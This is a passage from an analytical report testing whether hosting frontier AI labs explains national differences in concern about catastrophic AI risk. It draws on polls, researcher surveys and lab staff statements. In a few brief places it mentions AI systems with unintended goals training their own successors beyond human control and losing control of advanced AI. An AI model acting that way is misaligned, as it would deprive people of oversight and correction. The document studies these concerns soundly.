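Economic strategy and proximity to AI labs can both be valid explanations. Economic strategy mainly affects what governments are willing to say and do, and it could hide real concern among officials in Tokyo or Seoul. If it does, private interviews with officials would show smaller differences between countries than a comparison of laws does.

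### Diplomacy

Diplomacy could have the opposite effect and make governments without frontier labs look more concerned than they are. A middle power can't match American spending on chips, but it can host a summit, write a testing standard or set up a safety institute. Britain held the first AI safety summit in November 2023, and South Korea co-hosted the second in May 2024. A country with an institute has something to offer American and British officials, and its staff get invited to meetings where they can learn about new models.

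Supporters of this strategy argue that a government with no lab to regulate can influence the technology only through other governments, and that taking safety seriously is an easy way to be heard. They don't regard this as cynical. Leicht thinks middle powers waste their limited influence on such projects. Both sides agree that the desire for influence explains much of the activity.

If the diplomatic explanation is right, governments with diplomatic ambitions and no labs should do as much visible safety work as the United States and China, which other countries have to consult anyway. The leverage mechanism in the proximity hypothesis predicts that host countries do more. Britain provides little evidence for choosing between the two explanations because it is a middle power and also has DeepMind's main offices.

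Timing is a better test because the focus of the summits has changed. France called its February 2025 event the AI Action Summit, and India called its own, a year later, the AI Impact Summit. Investment and development took up much of the attention that safety had received at the first meeting. A government that adopted safety to please its partners should have lost interest as the agenda changed, while one whose officials were worried should have continued, including with work that foreign diplomats rarely notice, such as emergency plans and funding for local researchers.

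The diplomatic explanation and the proximity hypothesis can both be true. Hosting a lab could make American and British officials more worried, while Japanese officials act equally worried because they want a say in international AI policy. Counting institutes and signed declarations would then miss a real effect of proximity.

### Culture

The best-known cultural explanation is about Japan and robots. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* recounts an argument a Japanese professor made at a meeting in the late 1980s. Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, finds spirits in everything, including rocks and tools, and doesn't treat humans as particularly special, so a robot can join society without threatening anyone's place in it. Judaism and Christianity set humans apart from the rest of creation, which makes a humanlike machine more disturbing. *Global AI Ethics*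 (2019) also points to popular fiction, since the robot many Japanese know best is Astro Boy, a friendly manga hero.

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) gives a more careful version of the cultural explanation. It starts from how people understand themselves. In many European American settings, people see AI as an impersonal machine, outside society and ranked below humans. In East Asian settings, people more often see themselves as connected to others and to the world around them. The researchers used these models to predict which kinds of AI people would prefer, then tested the predictions. African Americans' preferences combined features of the European American and Chinese ideals, which a simple division between East and West would miss. The paper also warns against treating cultural groups as uniform.

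The paper is about what people want from AI, so it bears only indirectly on catastrophic risk. Esade's *How reactions to AI are shaped by cultural differences* suggests a possible connection: people in individualistic cultures tend to see AI as a threat to their autonomy, while those in collectivist cultures tend to see it as an extension of the self. Americans should then be more afraid of losing control to machines than Chinese or Japanese people are. People in all these countries should fear mass death from an engineered pandemic, because that fear doesn't depend on how they see the self.

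The main objection is that supporters can use the same tradition to explain opposite attitudes once they know those attitudes. Shinto is supposed to explain why the Japanese readily accepted Sony's robot dog. Yet most Japanese families are unwilling to have robots care for elderly relatives, according to *Global AI Ethics*, and the Japanese are now more pessimistic about AI than most of their neighbours. A supporter could reply that people who see spirits in machines will be careful about which ones they allow in their homes. Similarly, the Christian belief that God gave humans a special status could make intelligent machines seem blasphemous, or it could reassure believers that no machine will ever replace them.

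Flanders and Nungsari found that broad values alone explain little of the difference in people's views on AI. They sorted about 41,000 World Values Survey respondents from 24 countries into 11 groups with similar values, without using their views on AI. The share who judged AI good for humanity ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups, and most of the disagreement was within groups. Secular reasoning was associated with a favourable view of AI in one group and, more tentatively, with an unfavourable view in another. Optimism about science and technology in general was the most consistent predictor, and was among the strongest in every country.

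These findings don't rule culture out. The survey asked whether AI was good or bad, so it may have missed larger differences in attitudes to catastrophe. But given these findings, anyone who offers a cultural explanation should say beforehand which attitude a tradition will produce, and in whom. Few such predictions exist, because research on the psychology of technology has mostly neglected culture, as Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) note in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*.

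If the usual contrast between East and West explained concern about catastrophic AI risk, the publics of China, Japan and South Korea should have similar levels of concern, well below those of the United States and Britain. If proximity to frontier labs explained it, China's level should be closer to those of the United States and Britain. Traditions also change slowly, so a sudden rise in Chinese concern after DeepSeek's success would be hard to explain by culture.

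### Comparisons that separate the explanations

Many of the obvious comparisons are nearly useless for telling these explanations apart. For example, proximity, wealth, language, funding and the usual versions of the trust and culture explanations all predict more concern in the United States than in India, so finding that difference would barely change how likely each explanation is.

China and Japan are a much better pair. China has frontier labs and Japan doesn't, but Japan is richer and less trusting, and neither country speaks English or receives much Western safety funding. Under most of the rival explanations, Japan should therefore be at least as concerned as China. If people in China were clearly more worried when asked the same question in similar conditions, that would strongly support the proximity explanation, and the opposite result would seriously weaken it. The United States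 and Canada are the next best pair, because they share a language and much of their media, and both are rich.

The table gives the order each explanation predicts if nothing else matters. Several explanations may operate at once, and a single country outside the predicted order would more often weaken an explanation than refute it.

| Explanation | Expected order of countries | Observation that would refute it |
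|---|---|---|
| Proximity (all groups) | United States, Britain and China above Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore | Similar countries without frontier labs show equal concern in all three groups |
| Wealth (public) | United States, Britain and Singapore, then Japan and South Korea, then China, then India | Concern is unrelated to income and office work, both between and within countries |
| Language (all groups) | United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, then Singapore and India, then Japan, South Korea and China | Canadians and Australians worry no more than the French and Germans |
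| Trust (public) | United States and Japan above China and Singapore | People who distrust technology companies worry no more than their compatriots who trust them |
| Funding (researchers) | United States and Britain, then Singapore, then China, Japan, South Korea and India | Researchers are equally concerned in places with and without philanthropic money |
| Economic strategy (governments) | Singapore above South Korea, Japan, India and China | Governments that start a catch-up programme show no less concern than those that don't |
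| Diplomacy (governments) | Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore level with or above the United States and China | Middle powers keep up their safety work after it stops bringing them influence |
| Culture (public) | United States and Britain above China, Japan and South Korea | Concern differs widely among the three East Asian countries, or changes sharply within a few years |

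## Do the publics of host countries worry more?

When pollsters ask people in several countries the same question about extinction from AI, Americans and Britons don't consistently worry more than people in countries without frontier labs. Canadians and the French worry about as much, and in 2023 South Koreans were the most likely of nine publics to call preventing extinction a global priority. Americans and Britons are among the more worried in polls about AI in general, but so are Canadians and Australians, and the Chinese are among the least fearful.

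### Polls about extinction

The British government commissioned the 2023 poll ahead of its AI safety summit. From 9 to 13 October, Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults online in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The poll asked whether "mitigating the risk of extinction should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had used almost the same words in a public statement that May. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, agreement was highest in South Korea, at 56%, and lowest in Germany, at 40%. No more than 13% disagreed in any country.

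South Korea had the highest agreement in the poll, although the hypothesis predicts that South Koreans should agree less than Americans and Britons. The widest gap, 16 points, was between South Korea and Germany, which the hypothesis puts in the same group because neither hosts a frontier lab. That gap is too large to be sampling error, since each national figure is based on about 1,100 respondents and has a margin of error of about three points either way. The Korean result also counts against the cultural explanation that East Asians feel less threatened by AI than Westerners do.

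However, respondents could agree that the world should guard against extinction without thinking it likely, and some people agree with almost any statement in a questionnaire. Countries ranked differently on other questions in the same poll. Support for having independent experts test powerful AI was highest in Britain and Singapore, at 76% each, and lowest in Japan, at 59%. Support for a government-backed safety institute ranged from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy, with Britain at 62%. More than half of respondents in nearly every country were worried about humans losing control of AI, and similar majorities worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

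In August 2025, YouGov asked people in nine Western countries to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Between 9% and 16% in each country chose AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. Among the 1,128 American citizens in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 34% chose climate change and 26% a pandemic. Only two of the nine countries, the United States and Britain, host frontier labs, and the share choosing AI in either was at most seven points higher than in any of the other countries. In another British survey, which offered no list, about 9% named AI.

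YouGov's British figures go back ten years. In 2016 only 5% of Britons chose AI, although DeepMind had been working in London since 2010 and its Go program had just beaten one of the world's best players. YouGov (2023) reported a sudden 10-point rise soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Britain had a leading lab throughout, so hosting alone can't explain the rise.

In the most recent comparison, Public First polled six Western countries for Politico in September 2026, asking how great the risk was that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. Between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country called the risk moderate, significant or almost certain, according to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az. The figure was 63% in the United States and 62.3% in France. Loupia reported in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* (2026) that only Germans and Spaniards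 were markedly less worried, which places Britain and Canada in the upper group with the United States and France.

A defender of the hypothesis could count France as a host because of Mistral, and three of the four more worried countries would then have frontier labs. The fourth, Canada, has none, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe, live there. Canadians may therefore hear warnings from respected local researchers without hosting a lab, as the community mechanism would allow.

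Americans differed more from the rest on the most extreme answer. In the United States, 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries. If that average gives each country equal weight, the other five average 11%. Only 31% of Americans wanted companies to go on building more powerful models, close to the bottom of the range of 30.6% to 39.8%. These two results are the best support for the hypothesis in any of the polls about extinction. However, they concern only one host country, and hosting would be a convincing explanation only if it produced a similar pattern in Britain.

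### How much the wording matters

Question wording affects the results far more than country does. In August 2025, at most 16% of Britons put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. But in a December YouGov poll of 1,287 British adults, 75% said they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. The two answers are compatible, since someone can worry about AI and still think nuclear war is the greater danger.

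Americans and Britons give almost identical answers to similarly worded questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That included 38% who were very concerned, compared with 29% in the British poll, but the American poll came after a month of alarming news.

Comparing polls with different wording can easily produce a false difference between countries. Nearly half of people in Germany, which has no frontier lab, fear that AI could wipe out humanity, according to *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), a press release from Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association. That is about 25 points below the 73% in the American poll. But when Public First asked Americans and Germans the same question, the gap was eight points at most.

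| Pollster | Date | Countries | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deltapoll | October 2023 | Nine, including Japan, Singapore and South Korea | Should reducing the risk of extinction be a global priority? | 40% (Germany) to 56% (South Korea) agree |
| YouGov | August 2025 | Nine Western | Which causes of extinction are likeliest? Choose up to three | 9% to 16% choose AI |
| YouGov | December, before the 2026 warnings | Britain | Are you concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity? | 75% concerned |
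| Public First | September 2026 | Six Western | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 55% to 65% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | United States | Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned |
| Bitkom | November 2026 | Germany | Do you fear that AI could wipe out humanity? | Nearly half |

None of these polls covered China or India, so they can't supply the comparison between China and Japan.

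### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 staff at frontier labs warned the public more bluntly than before, which gave pollsters a chance to test whether such warnings change opinion. SmarterArticles' anonymous blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes the events. Coxon, who had worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. The next day Evan Hubinger, the head of Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling AI far more capable than people.

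Their employers largely agreed with them. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his essay in favour of a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it. Coxon told the BBC that some colleagues had looked at buying rural property in case of disaster. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction.

Public First began its American interviews the day after Amodei's essay appeared and questioned 2,064 adults in three days. It found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk. In October 2025, 53% had told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The two questions are too different to support SmarterArticles' conclusion that the warnings "did move the numbers". A person who puts the risk at one in five might well call it moderate, but wouldn't call the outcome likely. Without the "moderate" answers,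 Public First's September figure would be 37%, and concern would seem to have fallen.

Quinnipiac offers a fairer comparison because it asked the same question before and after the warnings. In late September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, so there is no sign here of a general turn against AI. But because the question was about daily life, the warnings could have raised fear of catastrophe without changing the answers.

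American concern has grown over a longer period, mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about that outcome in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% now. YouGov published the article around the time of the warnings, so some or all of the interviews may have come before them. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a similar split in the Public First poll, with 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters seeing at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Hosting labs can't explain why liberals became so much more worried while conservatives didn't, because both groups live in the same country.

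In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings. The rising worry described in its title includes worry about jobs and other ordinary harms. Concern about a threat to humanity was already at 75% in the December poll, so it had limited room to rise. A change is more likely to show up in how strongly people feel or whether they rank AI above other problems.

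None of these polls shows whether the warnings alarmed people more in host countries than elsewhere. To find out, pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after the warnings, in both a host country and a similar country without a lab. But the American and French figures in the Public First poll are close, which suggests that any effect was not confined to one country.

Rivalry with China doesn't seem to have made Americans keener on fast AI development than people in other countries. In Public First's poll, 48% of Americans said that AI was good enough and that companies should pause its development. Across the six countries, the share who favoured slowing down ranged from 45.1% to 50.8%. Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that about 80% of Americans think it extremely or very important for their government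 to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China. Most Americans don't want a complete stop. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted to halt the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow it down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found more support for slowing than for stopping.

Few people in host countries act on these fears. SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people joined a February 2026 march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, organized by the campaign groups PauseAI and Pull the Plug. PauseAI called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The essay also notes that Gallup left AI off its March list of 16 national worries, though that omission reflects the pollster's choice of topics as much as the public's priorities.

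### Worry about AI in general

General polls cover more of the relevant countries, including China and India. In early 2025, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), 50% of Americans and 39% of Britons were more concerned than excited, compared with 28% of people in Japan, 19% in India and 16% in South Korea. But concern was also high in Italy (50%), Australia (49%) and Canada (45%), which have no frontier labs, and this weakens the survey's support for the hypothesis that host countries worry more.

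China is the largest exception. Only one country in the Morning Consult survey was less fearful, so Japan, South Korea or both must have been more fearful than China, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Chinese results need some caution, because online panels there tend to reach people who are younger, richer and more urban than the population, and respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. But these biases would have to be very large for the true level of fear in China to be near the American level.

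The Deltapoll results show that general attitudes to AI can be a poor predictor of concern about extinction. South Koreans were more likely to think that AI had more benefits than risks than to think the opposite, yet they were the most likely to call the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Germans leaned towards seeing more risks than benefits, but were the least likely to call extinction risk a global priority.

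General polls can also disagree. Italy tied with the United States as the most concerned country in Pew's survey. But Italians saw more benefits than risks in Deltapoll's survey, and in YouGov's they were one of only two publics to rate AI's effect on job security slightly positively. A country's place in one ranking is weak evidence unless another pollster finds something similar. The evidence is stronger for the United States and Britain because all four pollsters found their publics relatively negative.

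Nationality is also a weak predictor of what any one person thinks. In the International Social Survey Programme, a long-running academic survey, country accounts for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in people's attitudes to AI. Whether a country hosts a lab can explain no more than that, because the answer is the same for everyone in the country. National averages can still differ noticeably. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly overall, a share of 5% to 7% would mean that national figures typically lie 11 to 13 percentage points from the average.

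Differences within a host country can be larger than those between countries. In YouGov's polling, American liberals and conservatives are 17 points apart on whether AI might end humanity, while the six countries in the Public First poll span about 10 points.

### Wealth, language and trust

Americans are far more likely than Indians to be mainly concerned about AI, which fits the explanation that people in richer countries worry more. But only 14% of Indians told Pew that they had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans and Japanese. Indians may therefore be less concerned because they are less familiar with AI, and that could change quickly as more of them use it.

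The explanation fits rich countries poorly. Singapore is wealthy and has many office workers, so its people should be among the most worried, but they saw more benefits than risks in AI. Denmark is richer than Britain, but Danes are much more hopeful about AI. Among Danes, 42% expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks, compared with 25% to 28% of people in the four English-speaking countries YouGov surveyed.

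Fear for white-collar jobs is supposed to link wealth to worry about AI, but the evidence is mixed. According to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), about 70% of the British public worry about the economic effects of AI, and half expect something worse than a normal recession. But in each of YouGov's nine countries, between 67% and 80% of workers weren't worried about their current job. The English-speaking countries were spread across that ranking, though they clustered at the worried end when YouGov asked about future careers. If fear about work does affect general opinion of AI, it is probably fear about the years ahead and about other people's jobs.

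At least in the West, concern about AI tracks language more closely than proximity to the labs. In Pew's survey, an average of 47% were mainly concerned in Canada and Australia, close to the 45% in the United States and Britain and well above the 32% in France and Germany. YouGov found the same grouping, with 31% to 36% of people in the English-speaking countries expecting the drawbacks of AI to outweigh the benefits, compared with 14% to 27% in the others.

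Language is a weaker explanation for worry about extinction. In the Public First poll, the French were about as worried as Americans, although few of them follow American news in English. The explanation also fails in Asia, where South Korea, rather than English-speaking Singapore, had the highest share of people calling extinction a global priority, and where Pew's survey found much less worry in India than in Japan. English-speaking Western countries also share other things, such as political traditions and labour laws, and one of these may matter more than language.

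Distrust of AI companies is widespread in both Western host countries. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, including 45% who had none. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that about 60% of Britons dislike the AI giants. India is consistent with the same explanation, because trust in regulation is higher there. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans.

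Japan doesn't fit the idea that distrust causes fear, since its people are distrustful yet less alarmed than Americans. If distrust leads to indifference there and to fear in the United States, something else has to explain the difference. Distrust could be causing the growing worry among American liberals, if that worry comes from their anger at technology executives who have moved closer to Trump. YouGov's figures are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

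About half of Americans told Public First that the industry leaders who issued warnings about AI were sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were a marketing stunt. Yet only 24% trust those leaders a lot or somewhat. Many people evidently find executives more believable when they warn about their own products than when they praise them. The sceptical European policymakers Leicht describes reacted differently, so lessons from ministers' meetings with lab executives may not apply to the public.

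### South Korean and Japanese attitudes

South Koreans expect AI to destroy jobs. So do people in much of the world, according to Pew's September 2026 survey of 37 countries, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. Yet in the 2025 survey, South Korea had the lowest share of people who were mainly concerned about AI, at 16%. The format of the 2025 question partly explains this. Most South Koreans chose the middle answer, that they were equally excited and concerned, so the 16% leaves out many people who also had concerns.

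People can also expect job losses and still feel secure. Most Westerners, too, expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, but few worry about their own. South Koreans have extra reasons to see an upside. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory that AI chips need, so the AI boom brings the country exports and well-paid work. South Korea's population is also ageing and shrinking, so automation looks more like a remedy for a shortage of workers than it does in a country with many young job-seekers. These explanations are plausible, but testing them would require a survey that asked South Koreans for their reasons.

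The 2023 poll suggests that many South Koreans welcome AI for the sake of the economy but still want governments to guard against catastrophe. Low scores on general worry are therefore poor evidence that the Korean public dismisses catastrophic risk or would resist safety measures.

Japanese people show little enthusiasm or alarm about AI. In 2023, more of them saw AI as mainly a risk than as mainly a benefit, but they supported independent testing and a safety institute less than any other public did. In Ipsos' surveys, they have been among the least nervous and least excited about AI. This may be because many Japanese non-users are indifferent to AI, and people who consider a technology irrelevant have little reason to expect great benefits or a disaster from it. If this is the main cause, alarm should rise as more Japanese people use AI at work.

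Part of the difference may come from how people answer surveys. Researchers have long found that Japanese respondents choose the middle of a scale more often than Americans do. This habit would lower both the share who are excited and the share who are worried, which is the pattern Ipsos found. It would also make Japan look less concerned than the United States even if people in both countries felt the same. A pollster could check whether Japanese respondents are calm about AI in particular or only cautious in their answers by asking about familiar dangers, such as earthquakes, in the same questionnaire.

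## Are researchers nearer the labs more concerned?

Some of the most alarmed people in AI work at frontier labs, but no survey has shown that researchers in host countries worry more than researchers elsewhere. In the largest survey of AI researchers, those in industry were no more likely than academics to name existential risk as their main worry.

Any effect of proximity to the labs should be easier to find among researchers than among the public, because the information and community mechanisms should both affect researchers more strongly.

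### What worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses from 92 countries. Among those who gave their country of work, 25% were in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. About three quarters of the sample worked at universities or research organisations.

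The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team coded all 3,718 answers by hand, placing each in up to three of 51 categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of answers, and alignment and control (keeping AI in line with human values) for 4.0%. Malicious use was the most common category, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%.

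The share worried about catastrophe could be somewhat higher than 3.4%, because some related answers went into the categories "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). These five categories would add up to 12% if no answer appeared in more than one of them. The malicious use category might also include researchers who fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, as well as those thinking of fraud.

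*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about the same share of researchers named existential risk in universities as in industry. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because "industry" includes insurers and carmakers as well as OpenAI, and frontier lab staff are probably a small part of it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of researchers on a different topic, recommends studying the developers of frontier systems separately for a similar reason. The UCL team found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about the risks of AI.

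The paper doesn't break down the worries by country. The team compared researchers in Britain with the rest and found no substantial differences on any major issue, but the rest included many researchers in the United States and China, which also host frontier labs. The British sample was also small. About 410 respondents worked in Britain, and at the average rate only about 14 of them would have named existential risk. Even if the true British rate were 5%, the difference could easily go undetected in a sample of that size.

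O'Donovan and colleagues have the country of work for 3,765 respondents, so they could compare the United States, Britain and China with everywhere else. That comparison would still be incomplete for East Asia, because the survey was only in English and went to people who had published in English. Japanese and Korean researchers who work mainly in their own languages are the least likely to have read the English-language warnings, so leaving them out could hide a real difference between host countries and others.

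### Asking for a probability

Concern looks much higher when researchers estimate how likely a catastrophe is. AI Impacts, an American research group, has collected such estimates several times since 2016. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, half put the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that roughly 40% gave a figure above 10%.

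These answers are consistent with the UCL results. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. UCL respondents had to choose a single worry, while AI Impacts asked everyone about extinction, including those who would never have raised it. Polls of the British public show the same pattern.

Asking for a probability may also inflate the answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take part. He declined after reading the questions, objecting that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics did the same, the respondents were more worried than the field as a whole. An open question understates concern because it misses fears that people hold but don't put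 first.

Testing the proximity hypothesis requires comparing answers to the same question across countries. The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, found a large difference between regions, but it was about timing. Researchers from Asia typically expected machines to outperform people at every task within about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74. The "Asia" group combined China with countries that have no frontier lab, so even a similar question about extinction would not have separated countries that host labs from those that don't.

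Researchers who expect powerful AI soon don't always fear it. In the UCL survey, 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't. But the first group was also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The researchers from Asia who forecast short timelines in 2016 could therefore have been more fearful, more enthusiastic or both.

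### Support for slowing down

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35% of researchers wanted AI development to go faster and about 35% wanted it to go slower, as The Decoder reported. But 15.6% chose "much faster", about three times the share who chose "much slower". A year later, about four in ten of the UCL respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew (2025).

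By the autumn of 2026, more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The three questions differ, since someone can oppose the fastest possible development and still be happy with the current pace, and the 2026 question was about frontier models only. But a rise from about a third to more than half is large enough that opinion has probably changed.

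That rise doesn't show whether proximity to the labs matters, because the total for all respondents would look the same whether the increase came mainly from Americans or from researchers everywhere. A useful breakdown would compare the increase in host countries with that in Japan, South Korea and India.

Most international surveys of experts are too small to compare researchers by country. In the study described in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), 272 specialists from 37 countries, about seven per country on average, ranked the risks of AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks they see and which remedies they favour. It predicts that the answers will be contradictory at first, then converge as the risks become clearer. If the survey also included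 enough Japanese and Korean researchers, it would directly test whether researchers nearer the labs are more concerned.

### Staff at frontier labs

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement describes "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asks the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it. According to Fortune (2026), a central concern was that AI systems with goals their developers never intended would design and train their own successors faster than people could.

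The statement shows that concern is common at the labs, but not how common, because the signatories chose to sign and there is no count of colleagues who disagreed. Signatories also don't have to believe that catastrophe is likely, since someone who puts the risk at 1% might still want governments to be able to slow AI development.

Some current and former lab researchers have given much higher figures than the typical AI Impacts respondent. Besides Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no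 number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

These estimates can't be averaged, because they cover different periods and make different assumptions. Journalists also have little reason to quote a lab engineer who isn't worried.

Even a representative survey of lab staff would not show whether working at a lab makes people more worried or worried people are more likely to join one. Anthropic's stated focus on safety, for example, attracts people who were already concerned. A researcher could separate these effects by surveying new employees when they start and again two years later. Surveying staff at DeepSeek or Moonshot AI would be especially informative, because they work close to the frontier but far from the safety community in San Francisco.

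*The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, found that 91% of the Anthropic employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so the staff's higher expectations don't seem to come from a very different view of current models. But the survey measured expected capability, not fear, and employees who expect such discoveries may welcome them.

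Experts outside the labs have also expected slower progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts were for much slower progress than lab leaders predicted when they warned of imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. AI did so in 2026. This gives some support to the idea that people at the labs hear about coming advances sooner. But lab leaders also have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, and one correct forecast doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

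Sociologists of technology, by contrast, have found that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed, who see the results without the problems behind them. O'Donovan and colleagues consider their results consistent with this pattern. If the pattern holds for AI, working near a frontier model should make people less confident both that it is safe and that it will cause a disaster. Lab researchers' estimates of the risk vary widely, as this account predicts, but several are far higher than uncertainty alone would explain.

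### Familiarity with safety ideas

Researchers near the labs may worry more because they know more of the arguments. A survey by Field tested the link between knowledge and concern in 111 respondents, mostly people who had written machine learning papers, graduate students and researchers on a safety fellowship in Cambridge. He asked how well they knew terms from safety research, such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. Among them, 63% had at most heard of the term.

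The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. One such concept is "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among participants who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But familiarity explained little of the overall disagreement. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view.

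Knowing the terms used in safety research is different from knowing AI, and the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. A supporter of the hypothesis could argue that labs spread both kinds of knowledge, but a sceptic could argue that people who read a lot of safety research absorb its assumptions along with its terms.

The sample is also weak. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and those already interested in safety were probably more likely to respond. At most about ten were safety researchers, most of whom came through the fellowship. On a five-point scale, safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry professionals. The industry average doesn't support the idea that researchers nearer the labs are more concerned,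 but it comes from fewer than 20 people, and working in industry doesn't mean working at a frontier lab.

Field's survey also included an experiment on whether reading warnings about advanced technology makes people more concerned. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, either one of three warnings or an ordinary news article about AI, and asked the same questions before and after. Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for years of working with colleagues who discuss the subject.

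Concern may instead lead to familiarity, since people who fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about it. Surveys of people inside the safety movement have a similar problem. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment this century was 25%. One commenter objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas.

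If familiarity with the safety literature raises concern, it could explain an apparent effect of proximity in two ways. Labs may spread safety ideas through talks, hiring and friendships, in which case proximity raises concern by making researchers more familiar with those ideas. Or the ideas may have spread for other reasons, such as the English language or philanthropic funding, in places that also had labs. In both cases, a Japanese and an American researcher who knew the safety literature equally well would be about equally worried. To tell the two cases apart, a study would have to follow researchers over time and record whether they learned the ideas from people at labs.

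### Safety research by country

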